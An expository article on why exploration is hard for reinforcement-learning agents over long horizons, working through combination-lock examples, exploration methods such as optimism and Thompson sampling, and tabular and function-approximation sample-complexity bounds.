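# Exploration over long horizons in reinforcement learning: why it is hard and what it means for safety

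## What exploration is and why long horizons make it costly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, in recent years, language models. Unlike a classifier, which learns from examples that people have labelled, the agent has no set of answers to learn from and finds out what an action leads to only by taking it.

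An agent has to divide its efforts between exploitation, which means taking the action that has worked best so far, and exploration, which means taking some other action to learn what it does. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes this trade-off as a central concept of the field. The difficulty grows with the length of the task. If reward comes only after a long chain of actions, and most chains lead to no reward, an agent can act for a very long time without any evidence about which actions are good.

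Exploration can be unsafe outside a simulator, because trying unfamiliar actions can cause harm, some of it permanent. Exploring too little is also a risk, because the agent's behaviour is then untested in any situation it did not reach during training.

### The basic terms in one example

An agent is in a corridor with twenty locked doors in a row, each with a red button and a green button. One button opens the door, and the other sends the agent into a side room, where it stays until the run ends. The correct button varies from door to door without any pattern. The agent gets a reward of 1 for getting through the last door and no other reward. Researchers call this kind of problem a combination lock, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents it as the classical example of why exploration needs care.

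The agent's *state* is the door it is at, or the side room if it is there. Its *actions* are the two buttons. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. "Press red everywhere" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at every door". One run from the entrance to the end is an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, H, which is 20 here. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it earns per episode. The policy that contains the full code has a value of 1. Value depends only on the states a policy reaches, so two policies that contain the code have the same value even if they give different actions in the side room, because neither reaches it.

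Regret and sample complexity are two measures of how efficiently an agent learns. *Regret* is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that acted optimally from the start. In the corridor, every failed episode adds 1. *Sample complexity* is the number of episodes the agent needs to find a policy within a stated distance of the best one. In *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Brunskill (2015) instead count the episodes in which the agent follows a policy outside that distance. One of their examples is software that tutors a new student in each episode. Its mistakes affect real students, so regret is the natural measure. For an agent that trains in a simulator, usually only the quality of the final policy matters.

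*On-policy training* uses only data that the current policy produced. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, contrasts it with off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that any policy chose, including human demonstrations. An off-policy agent could learn the code from a record of one caretaker walking through all twenty doors. An on-policy agent has only its own episodes, and as long as they all end in the side room, they all have a reward of zero.

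### Exploration, credit assignment and planning

When an agent fails at a long task, people often blame exploration, but the trouble may lie in credit assignment or in planning.

Planning means working out a good course of action from a model of the environment, without further trials. An agent that has the corridor's wiring diagram can use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. At door 20 the correct button is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, so standing at door 20 is worth 1. At door 19 the button that leads to door 20 is therefore worth 1, and so on back to the entrance. This takes 40 evaluations, two per door, even though there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of presses. The rules of chess are also known from the start, so a chess program needs no trials to learn how the pieces move, though it may still need enormous amounts of computation.

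Credit assignment means working out which action earned the reward. In a modified corridor, nineteen doors open whichever button the agent presses. At the remaining door, which looks like all the others, the choice determines whether the prize will be there at the end, but the agent sees no immediate effect. An agent that presses buttons at random finds the prize in half of its episodes, so exploration is easy, but it gets no sign of which of its twenty presses mattered. An agent that reasoned perfectly could identify the door and the correct button in about half a dozen episodes, because each episode rules out roughly half of the forty possible explanations (twenty doors, two buttons). Many learning algorithms do much worse. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) explains that most methods use closeness in time as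 a stand-in for cause, so they reinforce the last few actions before the reward whether or not those actions produced it.

The same survey separates exploration from credit assignment using a task in which the agent must pick up a key and later use it to open a door to reach a reward. The agent needs exploration to reach the reward for the first time and to keep reaching it, and credit assignment to learn from those successes. If its experience contains enough successes and it still does not improve, the problem is credit assignment. How many are enough is an open question, and the answer differs between algorithms, so the boundary is less clear in practice.

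The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that, before changing the algorithm, researchers check whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward and whether a scripted expert can solve the task. It also warns that safety filters, which replace dangerous actions with safe ones, may turn many different proposed actions into the same executed action. A researcher who logs only the proposed actions will then overestimate how much the agent explored.

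### The combination lock in numbers

An agent that tosses a coin at each of the twenty doors opens them all with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. With H doors and A buttons at each, the chance is 1/Aᴴ. At one episode per second, a coin-tossing agent would wait about twelve days on average for its first reward with twenty doors, and about 35,000 years with forty.

Now suppose the agent records what it has tried and can see when it has landed in the side room. Each failed episode then shows it that the last button it pressed was wrong for that door. In the next episode it repeats the presses that worked, returns to the door where it failed, and tries another button. Each door has A−1 wrong buttons, so the agent fails at most H(A−1) times and reaches the prize within H(A−1)+1 episodes. With two buttons and twenty doors, that is at most 21 episodes. If the code is random, the agent guesses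 right the first time at about half the doors, so it needs 11 episodes on average.

| Buttons per door (A) | Doors (H) | Chance of success per random episode | Most episodes needed with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 2 | 40 | about 1 in 1.1 trillion | 41 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 901 |

The last row has the same dimensions as a test problem in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019). That problem also has noisy observations and misleading rewards, so the figure of 901 holds only for the plain lock.

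The saving depends on the agent seeing where it went wrong as well as keeping a record, because it can then work out the doors one by one instead of guessing all twenty together. Suppose it could not tell the side room from the corridor and learned only at the end whether it had won. It could still use the record to avoid repeating failed sequences, but it would have to test whole sequences one at a time. That would take about 524,000 episodes on average, about half as many as tossing coins would take.

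How closely the lock resembles real tasks depends on features that a designer can change. Its doors share no pattern, so learning which colour opens door 3 doesn't help with door 4. If the same colour opened every door, two episodes would be enough. The lock also gives no partial reward, and the agent can't recover from a mistake within an episode. Some current training problems share much of this structure. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, language models that learn to reason typically receive a reward only for the final answer, and one early mistake can invalidate everything after it. But a language model starts with a great deal of prior knowledge, so its guesses are far better than coin tosses. The lock shows how hard exploration over a long horizon is for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and an agent in a real task may start with much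 more.

### Random exploration and strategic exploration

Random exploration chooses actions by chance and doesn't track what remains untried. The best-known method is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward with probability 1−ε and a random action with probability ε. This gives no advantage in the lock, because the agent has no reward estimates that favor one button over another. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that in a two-button lock, an agent whose estimates all start at zero presses each button with probability 1/2, whatever ε is, and needs at least 2ᴴ episodes on average to see the reward.

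That calculation is for an agent that breaks ties at random. An agent that always breaks them in favour of red can do far worse. With ε at 0.1 it presses green only one time in twenty, and if ten of the twenty doors need green, its chance of success per episode falls to about 1 in 17 trillion. Even after the agent has learned the whole code, an ε of 0.1 makes it press at least one wrong button in about 64% of episodes. Designers usually lower ε as training goes on to reduce these errors, but this doesn't help an agent that has yet to find the prize.

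An entropy bonus is another common method. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and the bonus adds a small reward for higher entropy. This stops an agent from settling on one behaviour too early. In the lock, where every episode gives zero reward, the bonus is the only signal the agent receives, and it pushes the policy towards choosing uniformly at random at every door. The chance of success is then 1 in 1,048,576 again.

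O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, tested a method of this family, soft Q-learning, on a problem called DeepSea. The agent starts at the top left of a square grid and at each step moves down one row and one column left or right. The only positive reward is at the bottom right, but each move to the right carries a small penalty, so the immediate rewards favor moving left. Soft Q-learning failed to scale as the grid grew. Thompson sampling scaled well, both with a separate record for every state and with a small neural network. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one guess about how the environment works before each episode, with odds that match the evidence so far, and follows the best policy for that guess until the episode ends. Keeping to a single guess can take the agent to a distant part of the grid that it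 has not yet tested.

Random methods remain popular because they are simple and assume little about the task. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that entropy-based algorithms can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck. Small changes can also improve random methods. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) has the agent repeat a random action for several steps, which helps when progress requires doing the same thing for a while, such as crossing a room. Repetition does not help in a corridor where the correct sequence of actions has no pattern.

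Strategic exploration steers the agent towards states and actions it has little information about. One way to do this is optimism, where the agent assumes that every untried action leads to the best possible outcome. In the corridor, an optimistic agent walks through the doors it can already open and presses the first untested button. This is the procedure that needs at most 21 episodes. Proofs extend the result to small environments with randomness, where the number of episodes needed grows only as a modest power of the horizon. Another way is a novelty bonus, an extra reward that shrinks as the agent visits a state more often.

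A novelty bonus can still leave parts of an environment unexplored. *PC-PG* (2020) reports an experiment on a pair of locks with ten actions per step, where each correct step incurs a small penalty and a dead state incurs none. PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, succeeded only with a horizon of 2, because at longer horizons it learned to avoid the penalties by heading for the dead states. With a novelty bonus added, it succeeded about half the time, because it reached the end of one lock but did not reliably try the other. The paper's algorithm explores using a set of earlier policies that together cover the states reached so far, and it succeeded in every run at every horizon tested.

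### Three meanings of "optimal" exploration

Researchers call an exploration method optimal in three different senses, and a method can satisfy one while failing another.

A method is best in the worst case if no other method has a smaller maximum regret over all the environments it might face. In the corridor, no fixed order of guesses can guarantee fewer than 20 failures, because some code makes every first guess wrong. The record-keeping agent matches this limit by failing at most 20 times.

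A Bayes-optimal method earns the most reward on average, given prior beliefs about which environments are likely. If there is good reason to expect that nine doors in ten need red, an agent that tries red first fails about twice on average instead of ten times. If that belief is wrong and every door needs green, the same agent fails twenty times. For most problems nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal method exactly, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with how far ahead the method looks. Thompson sampling approximates it with less computation.

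A method is eventually optimal if its behaviour approaches the best possible, however long that takes. In the corridor, an agent that chooses each action by coin toss until it first reaches the prize, and then repeats the winning sequence for ever, meets this standard even though it fails about a million times first.

The standards can differ on whether to explore at all. In a simplified version of an example from O'Donoghue and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 1. Another gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent does not know which. Pressing the unknown button once loses at most 3 compared with pressing the safe one. If the agent has 1,000 presses left and its prior gives the unknown button one chance in a thousand of being good, testing the button has an expected gain of about 1 and an expected loss of about 3, so the Bayes-optimal agent never presses it.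 An agent that guards against the worst case tests it immediately, because never testing it could mean missing out on a total reward of 1,000.

A Bayesian agent can explore too little even with unlimited time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, recount an earlier proof that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, eventually stops exploring and so does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a Bayesian agent does learn enough to act well if another policy explores for it, so the failure comes from the data the agent collects itself.

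Lattimore and Hutter also show that no agent that discounts future rewards in a computable way can achieve the strictest form of eventual optimality, in which the agent's expected future reward must converge to the best achievable in every such environment. Their argument depends on a long horizon. In one environment, pressing "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing "down" gives nothing. An agent that converges on the best behaviour there must, after some time, stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical except that, from that time on, a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 on every later press. The agent never makes that run, so it never finds out which environment it is in.

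Even an agent that satisfies the definition may perform badly. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that blunders into a terrible state it can't escape counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do any better from there.

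## Proofs about small problems, where a long horizon adds almost no cost

Lattimore and Hutter's negative result concerns agents that have to cope with every environment a computer could simulate. Guarantees are much stronger for tabular problems, which are small enough for the agent to keep a separate entry for every pair of state and action. With S states and A actions there are S×A entries, so the twenty-door corridor needs 40. The theory also assumes that the environment is a *Markov decision process*, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

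For tabular problems, researchers have proved that the number of episodes an agent needs can be almost independent of episode length. The proofs rely on optimism and on several assumptions that often fail in real tasks.

### Optimism step by step

An optimistic agent starts with an empty table and repeats the same loop in every episode:

1. For each state and action, it looks up n, the number of times it has tried that action there. From what happened on those tries it estimates the average reward and the chance of each next state.
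2. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward. The bonus is largest when n is zero and shrinks as n grows, usually in proportion to 1/√n.
3. It plans as if the bonuses were real rewards, working backwards from the last step. The optimistic value of an action is its estimated reward, plus its bonus, plus the average optimistic value of the states it may lead to. The agent caps this sum at the most reward the rest of the episode could pay.
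4. It follows the plan for one episode and adds what it observed to the table.

The bonus is proportional to 1/√n, so it halves when the number of tries quadruples. It has this form because the average of n random outcomes typically misses the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. With a suitable constant multiplier, the bonus almost always keeps the estimate above the true value.

Because no estimate is below the true value, the value the agent predicts for its plan is at least the value of the best policy. If the plan does about as well as predicted, it is therefore close to the best. If it does much worse, it must have passed through entries with large bonuses, which are entries the agent has rarely tried. Trying them again shrinks their bonuses, which limits the total shortfall. If the nth try of an entry loses at most 1/√n in reward, then n tries lose at most 2√n, and T tries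 spread over S×A entries lose at most 2√(SAT). With 40 entries, the average loss per try is at most 0.13 over 10,000 tries and 0.013 over a million. The square roots in the regret bounds below come from this sum.

In the combination lock, each button always does the same thing, so the agent learns what a button does from one press and can then drop its bonus to zero. Planning backwards carries the optimistic value of the first untested button back to the entrance, so the agent walks straight to the door with that button. Without this planning, a bonus at door 7 would give the agent no reason to press one button rather than another at door 1.

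Langford's encyclopedia entry *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* compares how many exploratory actions different algorithms need on a version of the lock in which a wrong button sends the agent back to the start. With S states and A buttons, random ε-greedy exploration needs on the order of Aˢ. Two algorithms that explore strategically need at most S²A and SA, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on accuracy and horizon. For twenty states and two buttons, those bounds are 800 and 40. No algorithm can do better than order SA in every environment.

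### E3 and R-max

The algorithm behind the S²A figure is E3, short for "explicit explore or exploit". Kearns and Singh published it in 1998 and gave the full analysis in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Earlier guarantees for general Markov decision processes held only in the limit. Q-learning, for example, converges to the right values if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but the theorem doesn't show how to arrange those visits or bound the number of steps. Kearns and Singh proved that the number of actions E3 must take to perform near-optimally, and the computation it needs, grow only polynomially with the number of states, the time scale of the problem and the required accuracy.

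E3 builds a model of the environment and keeps exploring while it can find an efficient way to learn more. When it can't, the best policy in the model is close to the best policy in the real environment, so E3 switches to it.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) removed the switch between exploring and exploiting. Its agent initially assumes that every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum for ever. Once the agent has tried an action often enough, it replaces the assumption with the observed frequencies. It always follows the best plan in its current model, and the paper proves that such a plan either earns close to the best possible reward or has a good chance of reaching something the agent does not yet know. Textbooks of the time listed optimistic starting values among ad hoc techniques, and this proof gave them a formal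 justification. R-max also works in two-player games, where an opponent could prevent an agent from carrying out a separate exploration phase.

A polynomial bound can still be too large to be practical. R-max treats an action in a state as known after roughly (4NT/ε)³ tries, where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps the best policy needs to approach its long-run average reward, and ε is the permitted error per step (unrelated to the ε in ε-greedy). With ten states, T of 20 and ε of 0.1, that is about 500 billion tries of each action in each state.

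### Three factors of H

Later work lowered the bound to about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, and this was the standard answer for years. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an optimistic algorithm achieves this bound for every value of ε, up to logarithms. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, had already proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Under this bound, doubling the horizon multiplies the number of episodes needed by eight, but all three factors of H depend on how the problem is set up.

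Two of the factors of H come from the scale of the reward. The bound allows a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total for an episode can reach H, while ε stays fixed. Coming within 1 point of a maximum of 1,000 is much more demanding than coming within 1 point of a maximum of 10. If ε is instead a fraction η of the maximum, H, the bound becomes SAH/η². For ten states, four actions and a permitted shortfall of 10%, this is 400,000 episodes when H is 100 and 4 million when H is 1,000.

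The remaining factor comes from letting the environment's dynamics differ at every step, so the same action in the same state may have one effect at step 5 and another at step 6. The table then needs S×A×H entries. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues build an environment that makes this factor unavoidable. The agent starts in a waiting room, where it can stay for any number of steps up to a late deadline. When it leaves, it enters a room with several buttons. Each button leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except that one button has slightly better odds when pressed at one particular step. The good state gives reward only after the deadline, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. The agent has to find the right button and the right step among about H×A combinations, and it needs on the order of 10,000 tries to tell a 51% chance from a 50% chance. The full construction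 adds a branching tree of rooms, which multiplies the number of combinations by the number of states.

If the same button is better at every step, it no longer matters when the agent presses it, and this factor of H disappears. Dann and Brunskill's lower bound, for dynamics that stay the same throughout the episode, is SAH²/ε², or SA/η² after rescaling. In the example above, that is 4,000 episodes, whether H is 100 or a million.

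An algorithm that matches a lower bound in the long run may do badly for a long time first, a period researchers call the burn-in. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose own algorithm has no burn-in, list the burn-in of earlier algorithms for dynamics that vary by step. The first to reach the optimal long-run rate, in 2017, needed about S³AH³ episodes to do so, or 4 billion for ten states (S), four actions (A) and a horizon (H) of 100. Another needed S⁶A⁴H²⁷, which is more than 10⁶² for the same problem. After rescaling, the main term of both bounds grows only in proportion to H, so at long horizons the burn-in is much larger.

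### From an open problem to a bound without H

In 2018 the rescaled bounds seemed to show that long horizons did not make learning harder, which contradicted practical experience. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, suspected that the technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty. Most analyses capped the reward at 1/H per step so that an episode's total was at most 1. Under that cap the reward at the end of the twenty-door corridor is at most 0.05, so an agent can come within 0.1 of the best policy without opening any doors. Jiang and Agarwal proposed capping only the total, so that the whole reward could arrive at one step, and conjectured that the number of episodes would then have to grow polynomially with H.

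Zanette and Brunskill (2019) gave a partial answer in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*. Their optimistic algorithm, EULER, sets its bonus partly by how much the value of the next state varies, so it explores less where outcomes are predictable. With the total reward capped at 1, its regret over K episodes is at most about √(SAK) plus a term that does not grow with K. √(SAK) does not contain H, but the second term grows roughly as H²·⁵ when the horizon is long.

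Wang and others refuted the conjecture in 2020, as Li, Wang and Yang (2021) recount in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*. In the 2020 proof, learning is a search through a finite list of policies. Data from one policy can help evaluate others, so the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A list that contains a near-optimal policy for every possible environment has to distinguish transition probabilities that differ by about ε/H, so its length is a power of H/ε and its logarithm grows with log H. In total, the number of episodes grows as the cube of log H, so going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies it by eight. The method was too slow to run, but a practical optimistic algorithm called MVP followed, with regret of about √(SAK log H) + S²A log H.

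Li, Wang and Yang then removed H altogether. This is possible because longer episodes require more precise estimates but also supply more data. Suppose one machine never fails, and another fails at each step with probability 1/H, so it survives an episode of H steps only about 37% of the time. Telling them apart takes on the order of H steps of observation, which a single episode provides. The faulty machine survives five episodes in a row less than 1% of the time, whether the horizon is a thousand steps or a million.

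The algorithm of Li and colleagues gathers its data by running every *stationary* policy, meaning every rule that picks an action from the state alone and ignores the time. There are Aˢ such policies whatever the horizon, or 1,048,576 for ten states and four actions. The policy that the agent finally uses may still have to depend on time. Li and colleagues give the example of a state where staying gives a reward of 1/H per step, and leaving gives 1 once and nothing afterwards. Staying until the last step and then leaving earns almost 2, while always making the same choice earns 1. The drawback of their result is that the bound on the number of episodes, (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵, is exponential in the number of states. If the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, ten states, four actions and an ε of 0.1 give about 10²¹ episodes.

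Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, reduced the regret bound to a polynomial, about √(S⁹A³K). They traced one source of log H to how proofs sum errors over visits. The sum grows with the logarithm of the ratio between an entry's final and initial visit counts, and the final count can reach K×H. Their algorithm therefore starts by collecting samples for each entry. In each of these early episodes, it first heads for a chosen state and then gathers as many samples there as it can. This keeps later counts to at most a moderate multiple of the early ones, however long the episodes are.

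*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) proves a regret bound of about √(SAK) + S⁸A³. The term √(SAK) matches the lower bound for contextual bandits, where each episode is a single decision. As K grows, learning to make a long chain of decisions therefore adds no more regret per episode than learning to make one.

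The best achievable value of a state depends on how many steps remain, so the agent's estimates must be accurate for H different sets of values at once. In a standard proof, this adds a factor of log H. To overcome this, Zhou and colleagues use the fact that, when rewards are never negative, a state's value never rises as time runs out. If values are rounded to steps of 0.01, the value of one state can fall at most 100 times, so ten states can produce at most 1,001 different sets of rounded values, even in an episode of a billion steps. Plain rounding makes some predictable outcomes look random, so the final method rounds only values far from the average and handles the others separately.

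### The bounds in numbers

Total reward is at most 1 per episode, so regret after K episodes is at most K. A regret bound is informative only once it falls below K. The table shows when this happens for ten states and four actions, ignoring constants and all logarithms except log H.

| Result | Regret bound | Episodes before the bound is informative, H = 1,000 | Same, H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
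| Zanette and Brunskill | √(SAK) + S¹·⁵A·H²(√S + √H) | 4.4 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| MVP | √(SAK log H) + S²A log H | 3,800 | 7,600 |
| Zhang, Ji and Du | √(S⁹A³K) | 64 billion | 64 billion |
| Zhou and colleagues | √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | 6.4 billion | 6.4 billion |

The 6.4 billion in the last row is the fixed term, S⁸A³ = 10⁸ × 64. The other term, √(40K), overtakes it only near K = 10¹⁸. A simulator running a million episodes per second would pass 6.4 billion episodes in under two hours but would take about 32,000 years to reach 10¹⁸. By then the bound on the average loss per episode is around one hundred-millionth, far too small to matter to a designer.

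For any task people would actually run, MVP has the better guarantee despite its log H. With a thousand steps per episode, its bound is smaller until about 4 × 10¹⁷ episodes. MVP's fixed term would reach 6.4 billion only if the horizon had about seven million digits. The value of the 2026 result is theoretical. It shows that H can be removed from the bound without making the main term worse. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the fixed term can shrink or disappear. A proof that it must grow faster than S×A would show that sequences of decisions are harder to learn than single ones, at least early in training.

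All of these figures are upper limits for the worst environment of a given size. Zanette and Brunskill note that algorithms often do far better in practice. In the twenty-door lock, which is an extreme case, S⁸A³ is about 200 billion, but the record-keeping agent needs at most 21 episodes.

### What the proofs assume

The bounds in the table assume that the number of states stays fixed while the horizon grows. That assumption fits a machine with ten possible conditions that an operator maintains for a thousand days, but not the corridor, where every extra step adds a door and therefore a state. A corridor with forty doors takes about twice as many episodes as one with twenty, and the increase appears in S, the number of states. If every step of a long task leads to a new state, the task has at least as many states as steps, so a bound with no dependence on H still grows with the length of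 the task.

The cap on total reward is a choice of units, and it is reasonable when only the share of the achievable reward matters. If a designer cares about the absolute amount, and each step can give a reward of up to 1, the two factors of H reappear. The assumption that the dynamics stay the same at every step is more substantive. If the correct button at each door also depended on when the agent arrived, what it learned about a door at one step would be useless at another. Zhang, Ji and Du point out that an extra factor of √H in the regret would then be unavoidable.

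The agent must also be able to see which state it is in. Kearns and Singh named this as a caveat to their result, along with the assumption that the state space is small enough not to need function approximation (estimating values with a formula that generalises across states). Suppose an agent in the corridor can't tell the doors from the side room. It can restore the assumption by treating everything it has done so far as its state, but there are 1,048,575 sequences of fewer than twenty presses, so the table is no longer small.

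Restarts also matter because they limit the loss from a mistake to one episode. Brafman and Tennenholtz, who study an agent without restarts, describe a state where one action is good and any other leads somewhere with very low value. An agent without prior knowledge can't know which action is good until it has compared them, and it can compare them only if it can return to that state. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results mainly interesting for environments where every state remains reachable from every other.

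Without restarts, an agent can lose more reward when states are farther apart, even if it can always get back. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that for any algorithm, even one with prior knowledge, there is an environment with S states, A actions and a diameter of at most D in which the algorithm loses an average of at least a quarter of a point per step over the first DSA/32 steps. The diameter is the average number of steps that the best route takes between the two states farthest apart. With a diameter of 1,000, ten states and four actions, this period lasts 1,250 steps, and it grows in proportion to the diameter.

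The horizon-free results count episodes, and each episode still takes H steps. For ten states, four actions and a 10% shortfall, SA/η² gives 4,000 episodes, which is 4 million actions if H is 1,000 and 4 billion if H is a million. Li and colleagues count an episode as full even if the agent stops early, and note that every algorithm needs on the order of H samples to find a near-optimal policy. Kearns and Singh give an example in which even an agent that knows everything about the environment can wait a long time for a reward. The agent is in a state that gives no reward, and at each step it has a small chance of moving to a state that gives a high reward forever. If that chance is one in a million, the agent waits about a million steps for its first reward.

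## Proofs about large problems, where the cost can grow exponentially

Tabular bounds grow with the number of states, and in many tasks almost every state an agent meets is new. A robot's camera rarely records the same image twice. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its state is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

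For large problems, researchers have proved that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the agent has a compact and accurate description of its states. They have also found conditions that prevent this exponential growth, such as starting from a policy that already gives good answers a reasonable probability, as a pretrained language model may do.

### Why visit counts stop working

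If an optimistic agent never sees the same state twice, every available action has a count of zero and gets the same bonus, so the bonuses don't help it choose. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes counting as simple but unsuited to large decision spaces, and instead tests bonuses computed from a language model's internal representations.

The agent therefore needs function approximation. In the simplest form, each state-action pair has d numbers, called features, and the agent estimates the pair's value as a weighted sum of them. Theorists usually assume *realizability*, which means that some set of weights gives the exact optimal value of every action in every state. The agent then has only d weights to find.

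In supervised learning, where someone supplies the correct answers, the number of examples needed to fit d weights grows roughly in proportion to d, however many possible inputs there are. Researchers hoped that reinforcement learning would likewise need only a number of episodes polynomial in d and H, but realizability alone does not guarantee this.

### A tree with one rewarded leaf

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) builds its hard problem from a binary tree with H levels. The agent starts at the root, goes left or right at each level, and receives a reward of 1 at a single leaf. A tree with 21 levels has 1,048,576 leaves, and an agent that does not know which one gives the reward has to search them.

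The features can represent the optimal values closely, but they do not shorten the search because they contain no information about which leaf has the reward. Each state gets its own random direction in a space of d dimensions. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with d, so a modest d is enough for the whole tree. If the weights at each level equal the direction of the one state on the path to the reward, the weighted sum is about 1 for that state and about 0 for every other state at that level, which closely matches the optimal values.

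Du and colleagues prove that an agent can need exponentially many episodes once the error in the linear approximation reaches about √(H/d). This holds even if the agent knows the whole tree except where the reward is. They therefore attribute the difficulty to a mismatch of data, in which the agent does not know which states to fit its weights on, rather than to exploration in the usual sense. A polynomial number of expert demonstrations is enough to avoid the problem if the expert's policy is linear in the features.

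The approximation error matters in this example. When the environment has no randomness and the optimal values are exactly linear, an algorithm that Wen and Van Roy published in 2013 acts suboptimally in at most d episodes. Du and colleagues left open whether exact linearity would also be enough when there is randomness.

### Exactly linear values and a clear best action

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) shows that linear optimal values are not enough to make planning efficient. In the paper's environment, the optimal values are exactly linear and only the rewards at the last step are random. Any method still needs a number of samples exponential in the feature dimension d or the horizon H, whichever gives the smaller number, even with a simulator that can start from any state. The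 proof relies on the best action at the last step being better than the others by only an exponentially small amount, so that noise hides the difference.

The amount of data needed can grow exponentially even when one action is clearly best, as in many real tasks. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves this with an environment where the best action beats every other by at least 1/24 in every state.

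Their environment has m ordinary states, m actions and one dead state. Choosing action 7, for example, takes the agent to state 7 with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. Otherwise the agent goes to the dead state and stays there for the rest of the episode. One secret action is the best choice in every ordinary state. It gives an immediate reward and ends the game. Until the last step, the rewards and transitions for all the other actions don't depend on which action is the secret one.

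An agent can learn about the secret in two ways. It can choose the secret action by luck, or it can survive to the last step, where every reward depends on the secret. Both are very unlikely:

- The number of actions is about e^(d/288). With 5,760 features there are about 485 million actions.
- The chance of surviving H steps is at most (3/4)ᴴ. For 100 steps that is about one in three trillion.

The optimal values are exactly linear, and the weights are essentially the feature vector of the secret action. Regression could find the weights if the agent could observe the optimal values of ordinary actions. But an action's optimal value is what the agent earns by taking it and then acting optimally, which requires choosing the secret action. The agent would therefore have to know the secret action already to collect the data.

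With a simulator that can start from any state, the agent no longer needs exponentially many samples here, because it can begin at the last step, where the rewards are informative, and work backwards. By contrast, Wang and colleagues point out that in tabular problems the known bounds are nearly the same with or without a simulator.

Both constructions need an enormous number of actions. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work found a sharp transition when only one of the two optimal value functions (for states or for actions) is linear. A polynomial number of samples is enough if the number of actions is a small constant, but the exponential bounds apply again once there are more actions than features.

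### The combination lock with a disguised side room

The agent that solves the twenty-door corridor in at most 21 episodes relies on recognising the side room. If the side room looks exactly like the corridor, each failed episode rules out only the sequence of presses the agent tried. When the code is random, no algorithm can do better than trying the untested sequences one by one, which takes up to Aᴴ episodes. Optimism does not help, because every untested sequence looks equally promising. The corridor is then equivalent to Du and colleagues' tree, which has one rewarded leaf among 1,048,576.

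A weak clue after each choice is enough to avoid needing exponentially many episodes. Suppose each room has a lamp, which is lit half the time in the corridor and 60% of the time in the side room. The agent presses red at the first door in many episodes and counts how often the next lamp is lit. After about a thousand episodes, it can tell whether red leads to the corridor or the side room with an error rate of about 0.1%, and it moves on to the second door.

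| Doors (two buttons each) | Side room recognisable, most episodes needed | Faint clue from the lamp, 98% chance of success | No clue, most episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | about 7,300 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | about 18,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 41 | about 42,000 | about 1.1 trillion |

The disguised lock is a *partially observed* problem, meaning that the agent sees only part of the state. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the number of samples needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with the horizon, and that computing a near-optimal policy can be infeasible even for an agent that knows exactly how the environment works.

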